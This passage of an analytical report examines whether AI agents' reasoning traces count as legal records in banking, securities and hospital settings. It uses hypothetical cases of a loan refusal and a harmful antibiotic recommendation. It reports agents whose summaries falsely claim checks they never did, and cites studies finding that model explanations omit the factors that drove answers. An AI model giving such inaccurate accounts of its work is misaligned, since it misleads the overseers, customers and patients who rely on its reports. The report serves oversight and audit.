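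The lower fine may be the bigger danger for a company that relies on reasoning logs. Suppose the supervisor asks why the bank refused Marsh, and the bank sends only the summary, which states without support that the agent checked her income. The supervisor could treat the reply as misleading even though a model wrote the summary and nobody at the bank meant to deceive. The bank would be safer if it also sent the event log and explained that one model had written the summary by shortening another model's text.

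### Whether a trace is an event

The Act defines dozens of terms, but not "event" or "log". Legislators adopted it in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering. They are unlikely to have had reasoning traces in mind, so whether these traces count as event logs depends on how broadly the Act's general wording can be read.

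The argument for including traces starts from the purposes in Article 12. If an agent wrote that it would treat a district as a sign of bad credit, this would help identify a risk to fundamental rights. Korbak and colleagues defend monitoring traces on similar grounds. The trace can also affect what the system does next. An agent that chooses its own steps may be hard to follow from its tool calls alone. Marsh's event log shows that the agent never called the income-verification service, but only the trace could contain a remark about skipping it.

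Against this, the biometric list suggests that the legislators were thinking of times, inputs and names. Article 12 also requires a system to be able to record relevant events, which is a weaker requirement than recording the full text of everything it writes. The strongest objection is that customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can't read the raw traces. If Article 12 required readable traces, no bank could use those companies' models in a high-risk system without negotiating special access. Article 25(4) provides a basis for such negotiations, since it requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. But it would be odd for the EU to rule out most of the leading models through a word it never defined.

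The narrower reading is therefore more convincing. Producing a trace is an event in the ordinary sense, and a log could accurately record that the model wrote certain words at 10:14. The entry would be reliable evidence that the model wrote them, but the words could still be false. Article 12 permits such an entry but probably doesn't require it.

A bank that does store traces may take on additional duties. If its software automatically saves summaries in the same file as the tool calls, the bank would struggle to argue that the retention period and the authorities' right of access cover only the tool calls. It would also be storing more personal information about its customers, which it would have to justify under data protection law.

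### Traces and human oversight

Reasoning traces are arguably more useful under Article 14, which requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly with the tools available, and override it. *Recital 72* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that deployers should be able to understand how the system works.

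A summary could help with this. If the loan officer had read that the agent "checked" Marsh's income, the officer could have asked which document it used, opened the payslips and found the mistake. A summary can help in this way even if it is incomplete or unfaithful, because the officer uses it to decide what to check and then checks the file.

But Article 14 also requires that overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A clear paragraph that cites a ratio and a limit may make a refusal look better supported than it is. Most people need seven or eight seconds to read thirty words. The loan officer approved Marsh's refusal after eleven seconds, which left three or four to check it against the application and payslips.

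The event log provides that timing and is better evidence of the quality of the oversight than the trace, but it is still weak evidence. IAPP argues that an organisational chart does not prove oversight, and that a company needs to show who the reviewer was, what authority they had, when they were supposed to intervene, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Marsh's log refers only to "a loan officer". The bank can reasonably show summaries to its staff if it trains them to verify what they read, but displaying a summary on a screen doesn't show that anyone exercised judgment.

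### When the duties begin

The new dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. It left the wording of the logging articles alone but changed when they apply:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

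The National Law Review confirms that credit assessment is in the first group. The legislators said they approved the delay mainly because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The delay does not cover Article 73, which requires reporting of incidents with high-risk systems. But it does cover the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty probably has little effect until those rules apply.

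Systems already in use on the date that applies to them may escape the duties for longer, because the Act will cover them only once their design changes significantly. A bank that launched its agent in November 2027 could therefore continue without the required logs until it made such a change. That may not be long, because developers replace their models often and a supervisor could well regard a new underlying model as a significant change, although the Act doesn't settle the point. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

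The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where existing product law is strict enough to replace some of the Act's requirements for AI in regulated products. The logging rules could be among those replaced, so the logging duties for a medical device may end up different from those for a loan agent.

Companies preparing now have little detail to work from. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Two logging standards are being developed. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation, while the European one, prEN 18229-1, links that foundation to the Act and creates the presumption. Neither standard was final in early June 2026. The international one had reached its final draft, and the European one was still at the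 enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote.

iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the international standard. That would leave lenders less than six months before their duties begin. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the standard sets out capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. Neither its published scope nor the Act mentions reasoning traces.

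The European Commission has not yet filled the gap. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the requirements to later guidelines. In September 2025, the Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced draft guidance and a reporting template for serious incidents. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have issued one.

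### The six entries in Marsh's log

If the duties already applied, the bank's event log would go a long way towards meeting Article 12:

| Entry | What it contributes | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened the application form, with an income of 4,000 euros | Identifies the input behind a possible error | Whether the income was right |
| The credit bureau returned debt payments of 1,920 euros | Shows where the figure came from | Whether the bureau had the right debts |
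| The calculator returned 48 percent | Lets a supervisor check the sum | Whether the agent relied on it |
| The agent opened her profile, including her postcode | Reveals a possible risk of discrimination | Whether the postcode affected the refusal |
| The agent issued the refusal | Lets the bank monitor how often it refuses people | Why the agent refused |
| A loan officer approved it after eleven seconds | Lets the bank monitor human oversight | Whether the officer examined the file |

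The log's one clear weakness under Article 12 is that no entry identifies the model version, the bank's instructions to the agent, or the version of the lending rule the agent applied. If the refusal rate jumped one week, the bank could not tell from the log whether a change to the agent was responsible, which is the kind of change that logs under Article 12 are meant to help detect. The bank could fix this by adding these identifiers to each decision. It would also need them to repeat Marsh's case in a counterfactual test. Article 12 has no rule against tampering, which matters when someone has to reconstruct an incident from the log.

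Better entries would still not establish why the agent refused her, and Article 12 doesn't require them to. Its purposes mostly concern how a system behaves over time, and logs are much more informative about that when the bank has thousands of them. Suppose the bank looks at applicants whose debts were 30 to 40 percent of their income, which is within its limit, and finds that the agent refused 15 percent of them in one district and 6 percent everywhere else. No single trace would have revealed that pattern. Something else about the applicants in that district might explain it, so the bank would have to rerun a sample of the applications with only the postcode changed.

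If the refusals fell, the bank would have good evidence that its agent discriminated by postcode. Marsh would be closer to knowing whether her postcode caused her own refusal, but she still couldn't be sure. The agent put her debts at 48 percent of her income, well over the limit, so it might have refused her at any address.

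## Model risk guidance for banks

Marsh's bank would have to rerun thousands of applications to see how an agent behaves. This resembles model validation, which banks already do on their credit-scoring models. Model validation is part of model risk management, a bank's practices for testing, documenting and controlling the models it relies on. American supervisors issued joint guidance on this in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026. The new version does not cover generative and agentic AI, but it still describes well what a bank should know before it trusts a model, and a reasoning log can supply very little of that information.

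### The 2011 guidance and its replacement

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the 2011 guidance together. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It asked banks for five things:

1. Conceptual soundness: the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose.
2. Outcomes analysis: its outputs match what happens later.
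3. Ongoing monitoring: it continues to work as customers, products and markets change.
4. Effective challenge: objective experts, with enough standing in the bank to force changes, have examined it critically.
5. Documentation: someone unfamiliar with the model can learn from the file how it works, what it assumes and where it fails.

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the first four elements in looser language. It covers documentation much more briefly and describes it only as helpful, for instance in tracking recommendations and exceptions. It no longer includes the standard that a reader unfamiliar with the model should be able to understand the documentation.

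*Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced the guidance, states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise banks for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models may need it too. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

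None of this applies to Marsh's bank, which is European. Suppose an American bank with 200 billion dollars in assets uses the same agent. The new guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, as well as generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". It would therefore cover a statistical model that estimates the chance of default, but not a short program that refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of income, or an agent that reads and applies the same rule. If the agent consulted the statistical model, the guidance would cover the model's score but not what the agent did with it.

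The agencies let each bank choose controls for the systems their guidance excludes. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticises this for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI alone. The criticism is fair, because supervisors expect banks to use these systems for important decisions. According to a note by the law firm Goodwin, *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC reported in the spring that banks may expand their use of generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions". The OCC listed lack of explainability and unsettled validation methods among the problems.

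The agencies promised to ask banks and the public for information about AI "in the near future". The Daily Record (2026) described the request as still planned in June, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it since. The announced subject is model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, so it is unclear whether the agencies will ask about logs or explanations. In September, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced a separate consultation about banks' suppliers.

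The OCC has since filled part of the gap for its own examiners with a framework published on 4 November, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI of any kind, because a recent executive order adopted it as the government's term for AI. The OCC (2026) names credit decisions among the uses that examiners may look at. It suggests that a bank's controls should depend on what could go wrong, so a simple agent that can start payments might need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework's sixteen components include testing and "Documentation & Auditability", both as sources of evidence that a bank's controls still work.

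Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no new requirements for banks but treats some principles of model risk management as possibly instructive for generative systems. Under data governance, it mentions logs, prompts and outputs as new data that a bank creates and may need to control. That concerns who can read a log and how long the bank keeps it. The five older elements are more useful for judging whether the log's contents are true.

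### Testing a reasoning log against the five elements

To assess conceptual soundness, a validator would look at the agent's whole design: the language model, the bank's instructions, the tools, and the lending rule. Reading traces could help the validator find weak points. Suppose a validator runs 200 test applications and notices that several traces give an employment gap as a reason to refuse, although the bank's lending policy doesn't mention gaps. The validator can then remove the gap from those applications and run them again to test whether it affects the decision.

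A bank might go further and argue that the traces themselves establish soundness. The 2026 guidance accepts that validators can't always assess a model's theory, and suggests "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models instead. For a traditional credit score, such a measure might use the model itself to calculate how many points each input added or removed. A trace is more text from the model, and the hint experiments found that such text often leaves out factors that changed the answer. Before using traces as an interpretability measure, the bank would have to validate them separately from the decisions, by measuring how often they disclose the factors that matter in its own loan files.

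Outcomes analysis requires facts from after the decision, such as whether borrowers repaid, and a trace ends before those facts exist. At most, the trace contains a prediction that the bank can check later, which it could also get from the agent's output.

Logs are more useful for monitoring, because the bank can read them in bulk. If the share of summaries that mention missing documents rises from 5 to 20 percent in a week, something has probably changed, perhaps the applicants, the upload page or the agent. But the cause might also be the separate model that writes the summaries, which the developer can replace without changing the agent's decisions. Refusal rates and tool errors from the event log don't depend on that model.

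Under the guidance, effective challenge should come from experts who are objective and sufficiently independent. A reasoning log is not independent, because the system that made the decision also wrote the log. A reviewer can use the log as a list of claims to test, but approving the decision just because the summary seems sensible is not effective challenge.

The log does not meet even the old documentation standard. It describes one decision, and someone new to the bank could read 10,000 such logs without learning which model version produced them, what the developers trained it on, or which kinds of application it tends to get wrong. The bank could still include the log in its documentation as an example of the agent's output.

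Much of this would be a problem with any model a bank buys from a vendor. The guidance acknowledges that vendors may not hand over their code, data or methods, but it still expects the bank to understand the product's design and performance and to monitor its results. A bank can do a good deal of validation without seeing the raw trace by testing the agent from outside.

### Why one trace says little about an error rate

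A validator usually wants to know how often the agent gets a decision wrong. Suppose that the true error rate is p, and that the validator checks n decisions chosen at random. If errors are independent, the chance of finding none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest error rate that a clean result leaves plausible, a statistician would set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

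| Decisions checked, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An auditor can learn little about an agent's error rate from one decision. A correct decision could come from an agent that is wrong 95 percent of the time, and a wrong one proves only that the rate is above zero. Marsh's refusal is also not a random case, because an auditor would examine it only after she complained.

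The formula also assumes that the validator can recognise an error, which is difficult from the trace alone. The summary of Marsh's refusal contained a correct calculation based on an unverified income. Flawed reasoning can also precede a correct answer. When Jia and Mu planted errors in traces on school maths problems, the model they tested usually still got the right result. Counting bad traces would therefore not measure the rate of bad decisions.

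Validators test the agent on cases where they already know the right answer. The bank could take 1,000 old applications for which staff have confirmed the income from payslips, and run the agent on them. If it used the wrong income in 40, the error rate is 4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.8 to 5.2 percent. If correcting the income would move 15 of those applicants across the bank's debt limit, then about 1.5 percent of decisions are wrong for this reason alone. The bank can compare that number with a limit it set in advance and decide whether to fix the agent or stop using it.

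If the bank's engineers adjusted the agent's instructions until it did well on certain applications, validators can't use those applications to tell how it will do on others. They therefore test it on applications the engineers didn't use, which they call out-of-sample testing. They also do out-of-time testing, which uses applications from a different period, because an agent that worked well when interest rates were low may do badly after they rise.

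Validators also use back-testing, which compares past predictions with what happened. If the agent approved 10,000 loans that the bank expected to default at a rate of 2 percent, and 5 percent defaulted, it has been approving people it should have refused. Back-testing is much weaker on refusals. Marsh never got the loan, so the bank can't find out whether she would have repaid it. For cases like hers, validators can use benchmarking, in which they give the same files to experienced loan officers or to an established scoring model and compare the decisions with the agent's. The loan officers may be wrong too, but validators can use the disagreements to choose which cases to examine.

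A bank also has to run a language model on the same files repeatedly because its decisions, unlike most credit scores, can vary from run to run. If the model refuses an applicant in six runs out of ten, the stored trace comes from only one run. It may contain a confident argument for refusal, without any sign that the next run might have approved the loan.

One statistical advantage of reasoning logs is that a bank can screen all of them. Suppose that one refusal in 1,000 involves a serious fault, such as an agent inventing a debt. A random check of 300 refusals would have only about a 26 percent chance of including at least one such case, while a bank that refuses 100,000 people a year would wrong about 100 of them in this way. An automatic monitor that read every log might catch some of those cases. One reason to try is that the OCC's framework suggests monitoring rare events that could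 cause serious harm, as well as average performance. But the monitor would miss faults that leave no sign in the text, so its count would be a minimum.

### Britain and Canada

Neither the British nor the Canadian guidance excludes generative AI. SS1/23, the set of principles the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority adopted in 2023, defines a model broadly enough to include methods whose inputs or outputs are words or judgments. A loan agent that reads payslips and writes a refusal would therefore probably count as a model. Guideline E-23, from Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, explicitly includes AI and machine learning in its definition.

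| Guidance | Whom it covers | Generative AI | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | Mainly banks above $30 billion in assets | Excluded | 17 April 2026 |
| UK: SS1/23 | Banks with approval to use their own models to calculate capital | Covered if it meets a broad definition of a model | 17 May 2024 |
| Canada: E-23 | All federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies | Covered as AI | 1 May 2027 |

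The British principles also keep a strict version of the documentation test, under which an independent expert should be able to understand from the file how a model operates, identify its main assumptions and replicate its results. A reasoning log would not allow that. A bank that rents a language model may struggle to meet the standard with any records, because it can't replicate a result after the developer withdraws the model. It could at least keep the test files, the agent's instructions, a record of the exact model version and the results of repeated runs, so that an expert could check the bank's conclusions without the model.

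A bank that uses one loan agent in all three countries could find that British and Canadian supervisors expect a full validation while the American guidance doesn't mention it. It would be sensible to validate the agent once, to the strictest standard. None of the three countries' guidance calls for the model's reasoning text.

### Prompts, outputs and traces as securities records

Model risk guidance gives banks considerable freedom over which records to keep, but American securities law is stricter. A brokerage that fails to keep a required record breaks the law even if no client lost money. Since 2021, regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion for failing to keep work messages that staff sent through personal phones and apps.

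The Securities and Exchange Commission's main rule for brokers, Rule 17a-4, requires them to keep communications they send or receive about their business, including internal memos, for three years. Rule 204-2 requires investment advisers to keep a narrower set of written communications, such as those about advice and orders, for five years. Both rules are decades older than language models. Under both, whether a text counts as a record depends on its subject, sender and recipient, so identical text can be a record in one setting and not in another.

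Suppose a client asks a brokerage's AI assistant whether to sell a bond fund. The firm must keep both the question, as a communication it received, and the answer, as one it sent, even though software wrote the answer. If an employee instead asks an internal tool to draft an email to the client, the firm must keep the email once someone sends it, but it generally doesn't have to keep unsent drafts.

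The employee's prompt is a harder case. Because it went to a program rather than a colleague, it doesn't look much like an internal memo. But if the employee typed in the client's instruction to sell $20,000 of the fund and wrote it down nowhere else, the prompt may be the only record of an order, and firms must keep records of orders.

When an agent places the trade, its activity falls under the same duty. A broker's order record has to include the account, the terms and the times, which an event log can supply. The record must also identify the person who entered or accepted the order. This requirement is based on the assumption that a person did so, so the firm would have to explain an entry that reads "agent".

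Usually no one reads a reasoning trace. A trace that the firm's software stores unread is hard to call a communication, and neither rule mentions such text. It can become a communication when someone shares it. A firm that displays summarised reasoning beneath a recommendation has sent that summary to the client, and an employee who pastes a trace into a message to the compliance department has created an internal communication. The rules are less clear about reasoning passed between agents. A regulator could argue that this is the modern form of the internal memo, although the agents are tools of the same firm and no person has told another person anything.

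The format requirements support a narrow reading. Brokers must be able to produce electronic records in human-readable form, so a duty to keep every trace would raise the same problem as a broad reading of Article 12 of the EU AI Act.

Brokers must also store electronic records in a way that prevents overwriting, or keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion. A broker that stored a trace under these rules would have much better evidence than Marsh's bank that nobody had altered the text.

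FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, goes beyond the legal minimum in its 2026 oversight report, which suggests that firms consider storing logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when. It also warns that an agent's multistep reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. If a client disputed a recommendation, a broker that had followed this advice would know which model version to test, whereas Marsh's bank could not identify the version from its six entries.

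## Medical records and clinical decision software

American hospitals keep several records of the same treatment. A clinician's note explains the decision, an access log lists who opened the patient's chart, and for some regulated work an audit trail preserves every change. A reasoning trace most resembles the note, but no clinician has to sign it.

Suppose a hospital admits Martin Reed with pneumonia. The hospital's AI agent reads his chart and recommends a penicillin. According to the summary of its trace, he has no known allergies and the drug follows the hospital's guideline. Dr. Hale accepts the recommendation and writes in her note that she reviewed his allergies. Reed has a severe reaction. His chart has listed a penicillin allergy since 2019.

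### The note, the access log and the audit trail

The eCFR's *42 CFR 482.24* requires hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, to keep medical records with enough information to justify the admission, support the diagnosis and describe the patient's progress. Under the 2015 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the person responsible for providing or evaluating the care must authenticate each entry, with the date and time.

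A clinician's note can also differ from the thinking behind a decision, because doctors often write notes after they have decided and can rationalise. But because Hale signs her note, a lawyer can question her about it under oath, and her licensing board can discipline her if she lied. Nobody can do either to the agent. If she pastes its summary into her note and signs it, she takes responsibility for the statement about allergies, even though she didn't write it.

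Hospitals keep access logs because of HIPAA, the American health privacy law. The eCFR's *Technical safeguards* requires them to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information, to give each user a unique name or number, and to verify that users are who they claim to be. The rule doesn't list what each log entry must contain, but hospital software typically records the account, the patient, the page and the time.

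In Reed's case, the log shows that Hale's account opened the recommendation at 2:02 p.m. and approved the order at 2:03 without opening the allergy page. This is good evidence against her note, but it isn't conclusive, because the recommendation screen might have displayed his allergies or a nurse might have read them to her.

AI agents can make access logs harder to interpret. HIPAA's access rule covers software programs as well as people, so a hospital can give an agent its own account. If the agent uses a doctor's account instead, the log might show the doctor opening forty pages in two seconds. A slower agent's activity could look like careful reading, and a lawyer could mistake it for the doctor's.

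Stricter rules on alterations apply to electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires, such as drug trial data, but generally not to ordinary hospital charts. eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail showing when operators create, modify or delete a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. If a trial nurse enters a blood pressure of 150 and changes it to 130 two days later, an inspector can see both numbers and both times, but still has to find out which number was right.

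The same rule requires companies to validate these systems for accuracy and reliability. This validation tests whether the software stores and retrieves records correctly, so it would not make a stored trace a more faithful account of the AI's reasoning.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical note | The findings and reasons the clinician recorded | Whether the clinician did everything the note describes | The clinician who signs it |
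| Access log | Which account opened which page, and when | Whether anyone read or understood the page | The hospital that runs the logging software |
| Audit trail under FDA rules | What each version contained and when it changed | Which version was true | The company that validates and runs the system |
| Reasoning trace | What text the model produced, if the stored copy is complete and unaltered | Whether the text states what drove the recommendation | Nobody, unless a clinician adopts it |

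### Access logs in malpractice cases

Malpractice lawyers ask for these logs because a clinician may write a note hours after treating a patient, sometimes already knowing that something went wrong. They usually call the whole file an audit trail, since hospital software often logs both views of and changes to a patient's record. Published rulings mostly concern whether a hospital must hand over the file.

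In *Vargas v. Lee*, a patient sued Wyckoff Heights Medical Center in Brooklyn and asked for the audit trail covering the period after his surgery. The trial judge refused to order the hospital to produce it, but a New York appeals court reversed that decision in 2019. The court explained that an audit trail generally shows who opened a patient's records, when and where they did so, and what they changed. It found that this information could help show the timing and substance of his care. His lawyers also needed the audit trail to check whether the records they had received were complete and unaltered, and the hospital had not shown that producing it would be too burdensome. The court did not decide whether the notes in those records were accurate.

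A computer's log contradicted a doctor's notes in the murder case against Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester. Shipman visited Winifred Mellor at home on 11 May 1998, and she died that day. Her medical record included an entry about chest pain dated August 1997, which made a natural death from heart disease more plausible. But the practice's computer also recorded when each entry was typed, and investigators found that Shipman had added this one on the afternoon of her death. He told police he didn't remember doing so. In January 2000, a jury convicted him of murdering Mellor and 14 other patients.

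A late entry can be true, because doctors do catch up on their notes. The computer's log showed when Shipman typed the entry, but investigators needed other evidence to show that Mellor had not had the symptoms. Still, the timing alone made the entry suspicious, and Shipman could not explain it.

As with Marsh's payslips, lawyers could check the statement about Reed's allergies against the agent's event log. But if the trace also included a claim that Reed's age mattered more than his kidney function in choosing the drug, they could not confirm or refute it from a log of opened pages.

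### When decision software is not a medical device

American law also makes the explanation of a recommendation part of a test for whether software is a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision software falls outside the legal definition of a device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, dates from 29 January and replaced a version issued only three weeks earlier. The criteria are:

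1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or certain signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

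An agent that analysed Reed's chest X-ray would fail the first criterion, but one that read the radiologist's written report could pass it. A chatbot that gave the same advice to Reed himself would be a device, because the exemption covers only software for professionals.

The third criterion normally excludes software that gives one specific treatment instruction. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In one of its examples, which is close to Reed's case, software recommends a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA would regulate it.

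The fourth criterion also excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA links this to automation bias, which it says leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the software didn't raise. Even if a summary is short enough to read in an emergency, Hale would still need time to compare it with the chart. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA previously discussed this limit under the third criterion. Moving it has not changed the FDA's overall approach, and the agency still has not explained when a decision becomes time-critical.

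### Whether a trace supplies the basis

The FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians the software's purpose, its intended patients and the medical information it needs, and explain in plain language how they developed and validated it. The agency also recommends showing clinicians relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

A trace can't supply the description of the agent's development and validation, just as it can't for a bank's loan agent. Hale would need study results to learn how often the agent recommends the wrong antibiotic for patients over 65.

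The trace is more like the information about the patient, which the FDA says helps clinicians understand how the software applied its logic to that patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to a guideline's criteria. A useful summary of Reed's case would name the guideline and its date, list the facts that made him eligible for penicillin, and link each fact to his chart. Hale could then click on "no known allergies" and find the mistake.

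That would work even if the trace were unfaithful. "Basis" could mean the evidence that justifies a recommendation or whatever the software actually relied on. The test is meant to let clinicians use their own judgment, which supports the first meaning. If the facts are right and the guideline applies, Hale can decide that penicillin is appropriate without knowing how the model arrived at it.

But the FDA expects developers to identify the inputs used to generate a recommendation, and those inputs should not omit material information. Suppose Reed's insurance details led the agent to favour a cheaper drug. As with Marsh's postcode, the trace might never mention them, so Hale would not know to review their influence.

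A trace on its own therefore probably doesn't meet the fourth criterion. It could appear on a screen with the source documents, the developer's validation results and a list of inputs from the event log. The list is most useful for showing what the agent failed to read. An entry such as "allergy page: not opened" would have helped Hale more than additional reasoning in the trace.

The FDA also wants developers to avoid overloading clinicians and to put the most relevant information first. A raw trace of several thousand words would be hard to use on a busy ward. Developers could display a short summary and make the raw trace available, but only if their model's supplier gives it to them.

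The guidance is not binding, and developers may use other methods if clinicians can still independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. Covington criticises the guidance for its silence on AI, although it mentions AI and machine learning as techniques a developer might describe to users. The information it recommends providing does not include a reasoning trace.

### Federal disclosure rules for health software

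A separate set of rules requires developers to disclose much of the information that traces lack, but the government is about to remove those rules. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the programme that certifies electronic health record software. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These cover who built and funded the tool, its intended patients and known risks, the data behind it, how well it performs and how the developer monitors it. Developers must also apply risk management to these tools.

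According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users must be able to see the attributes in plain language, directly or through a link, and must be told whether a tool uses particular demographic data or social information about patients. Reed's hospital could learn from this that a tool was designed to use a patient's race or housing situation, which a trace might never mention, but not whether that information had changed the recommendation for Reed.

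In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and said it would "fully remove" the AI requirements, often called model cards. The California Department of Justice (2026) objected in February that removing them would be a step backwards for accountability. The final rule cuts only 14 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still eliminates the model cards (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). ONC published the final rule on 28 October, and most of it takes effect on 28 December 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress).

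Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the cards, compliance discouraged investment, and the FDA and a federal nondiscrimination rule already deal with the safety of algorithms. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some argued that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy, govern and check the tools. That is a good reply, because a committee choosing an agent for thousands of patients needs a description of its training data, even if a doctor treating Reed has little use for one.

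Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates the gap when it argues that the nondiscrimination rule will be the only federal minimum requirement left for many tools outside FDA device review. To stay outside the device definition, a tool must still let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, and the FDA recommends disclosing much of the same information about the tool's development and testing. But without a device review, a hospital buying a tool can't count on the FDA to have checked that information. Nonalgorithmic sensibly advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their contracts and ask for them again with every model update.

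### Testing medical models' explanations

Few studies directly test whether a model's explanation of a medical answer states what drove that answer. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues did so with medical exam questions. They used one language model to identify the facts in each question, such as a symptom or the patient's history, and to write new versions with one fact changed or removed. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered the questions and explained their answers. The researchers estimated how much each fact affected the answers and compared this with how much influence the explanations attributed to it. They found that some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced a decision.

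This resembles the hint experiments, except that the changed facts belonged to the patient's case, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know about Reed's agent. But exam questions are short and have one correct answer, while a real chart can run to hundreds of pages and more than one treatment may be reasonable.

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., also 2025) tested medical reasoning another way, by replacing the correct answer to each of 68 multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". A model that could rule out the wrong options on medical grounds should have chosen the replacement. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 16 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 38 for Llama 3.3 70B.

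The drop suggests that the models partly relied on recognising familiar answers, so a clinical argument written beside such an answer could appear to have contributed more than it did. But the experiment measured the models' answers, not what their traces disclosed, so it can't provide a faithfulness rate. The new option may also have made the questions harder for reasons unrelated to medicine. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so a hospital shouldn't apply the figures to a current one.

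In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Omar and colleagues ran a counterfactual test on nine language models. They used 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that changed the description of the patient but kept the clinical details the same. Across more than 1.7 million responses, the models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as having a high income. A hospital could use the same method to test whether insurance details affect its agent's choice of antibiotics.

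### How clinicians respond to explanations

The independent review test relies on clinicians noticing a bad recommendation when they can see its basis. Experiments give reason to doubt that they will, although the best ones do not isolate the effect of a reasoning trace.

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose hospital patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. Predictions from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with an explanation. Predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with an explanation. The difference between those two drops was not statistically significant, so the explanations did not reliably protect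 the clinicians from the model's bias.

The explanations in that study were images that highlighted parts of an X-ray. Text explanations might work better, because a doctor can check a written claim about an allergy more easily than a coloured patch on a lung, but they might also be more persuasive when they are wrong.

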